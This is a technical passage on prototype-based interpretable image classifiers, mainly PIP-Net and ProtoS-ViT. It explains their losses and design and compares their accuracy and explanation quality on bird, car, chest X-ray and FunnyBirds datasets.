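PIP-Net has no projection step because it has no prototype vectors to project, as Schlinge and colleagues note. Each channel of the backbone's output acts as a prototype, and a softmax over the channels gives the probability that a patch belongs to each prototype. PIP-Net illustrates a prototype with the training patches that activate it most.

In 2023, Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, in *PIP-Net*, argued that class labels alone can produce confusing prototypes. In their example, cartoon children are happy if the picture contains a sun or a dog. A network trained only to recognise happy pictures could use one prototype for both. PIP-Net therefore starts by learning from pairs of altered copies of each image, without labels. For the same patch in two copies, with prototype probabilities $\mathbf{z}'$ and $\mathbf{z}''$, the alignment loss is

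$$-\log(\mathbf{z}'\cdot\mathbf{z}'')$$

If two prototypes have probabilities (0.9, 0.1) in one copy and (0.8, 0.2) in the other, the loss is 0.30. With (0.5, 0.5) in both copies, the loss is 0.69, even though the probabilities are identical. The loss reaches 0 only if both copies assign the patch entirely to the same prototype. A second loss term penalizes prototypes that don't appear anywhere in a batch, because otherwise every patch could be assigned to the same prototype. The network then trains with class labels as well, and its non-negative last layer learns to use few prototypes.

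With a ConvNeXt backbone, PIP-Net reached 84.3% accuracy on the bird dataset. It used 495 prototypes in total but only about four for the predicted species in a typical photograph. Nauta and colleagues measured purity, which is how often a prototype's ten best patches show the same bird part. Purity was 0.93 for PIP-Net and 0.46 for ProtoPNet, but the backbone explains part of this gap, since PIP-Net scored 0.65 with a ResNet.

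PIP-Net can also leave an unfamiliar image unclassified, because its scores stay near zero when no relevant prototype is present. With thresholds that accepted 95% of cat and dog photographs, a network trained on pets wrongly accepted 0.9% of car photographs and 12.9% of bird ones.

Turbé and colleagues do keep prototype vectors in ProtoS-ViT, but never move them onto training patches. The network works as follows:

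1. A frozen vision transformer encodes the image, and a few added layers process each patch separately.
2. The network computes the cosine similarity of each patch to 300 prototypes, which the classes share, and applies a softmax across the prototypes.
3. Small filters process each prototype's activation map, so the score can depend on how the matches are arranged as well as on the best one.
4. The network takes the maximum for each prototype, sets values below 0.1 to zero and multiplies the rest by non-negative weights.

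ProtoS-ViT uses a sparsity loss to reduce the number of prototypes. On the bird dataset, it kept 39 prototypes, used about six per prediction, and reached 85.2% accuracy, compared with 90.5% for an ordinary classifier on the same kind of backbone. On the car dataset, it reached 93.5%, compared with 90.1% for the ordinary classifier.

Some of its prototypes have no obvious meaning. In a network that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays, the prototypes for pneumonia fell on white regions inside the lungs, as a clinician would expect. The prototypes for healthy images fell outside the lungs and seemed clinically irrelevant. Turbé and colleagues suggest that the network uses them simply to raise the score for "no pneumonia".

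#### Testing explanations on artificial birds

Turbé and colleagues compared the two networks with ST-ProtoPNet, which uses projection, on FunnyBirds, a dataset of computer-generated birds. Each of its 50 species has its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, legs and tail. Because the parts are known, researchers can remove one and check whether the explanation identified the parts that mattered.

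| | ST-ProtoPNet | PIP-Net | ProtoS-ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses projection | Yes | No | No |
| Accuracy | 99.6% | 81.2% | 96.8% |
| Prototypes per prediction | 20 | 1 | 6 |
| Completeness (does the explanation cover everything that matters?) | 70 | 62 | 92 |
| Correctness (do the parts matter as much as it indicates?) | 52 | 60 | 61 |
| Contrastivity (does it pick out the parts that distinguish species?) | 64 | 1 | 99 |

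PIP-Net highlighted a single patch, which did not overlap any part of the bird. Its short explanations and high purity on real birds therefore don't guarantee that the model highlights what it uses to classify an image.

The lack of projection can't be the whole reason for PIP-Net's contrastivity score of zero, because ProtoS-ViT also skips projection and scores 99. Turbé and colleagues attribute ProtoS-ViT's score to its frozen backbone, which keeps information about each part in the matching patch. Their further tests only partly support this explanation. With a trainable transformer backbone, PIP-Net still scored zero but ProtoS-ViT scored 95, so something else in PIP-Net's design or training must contribute. Adding projection alone wouldn't fix the problem, because a vector copied from a real patch can also contain information from elsewhere in the image.
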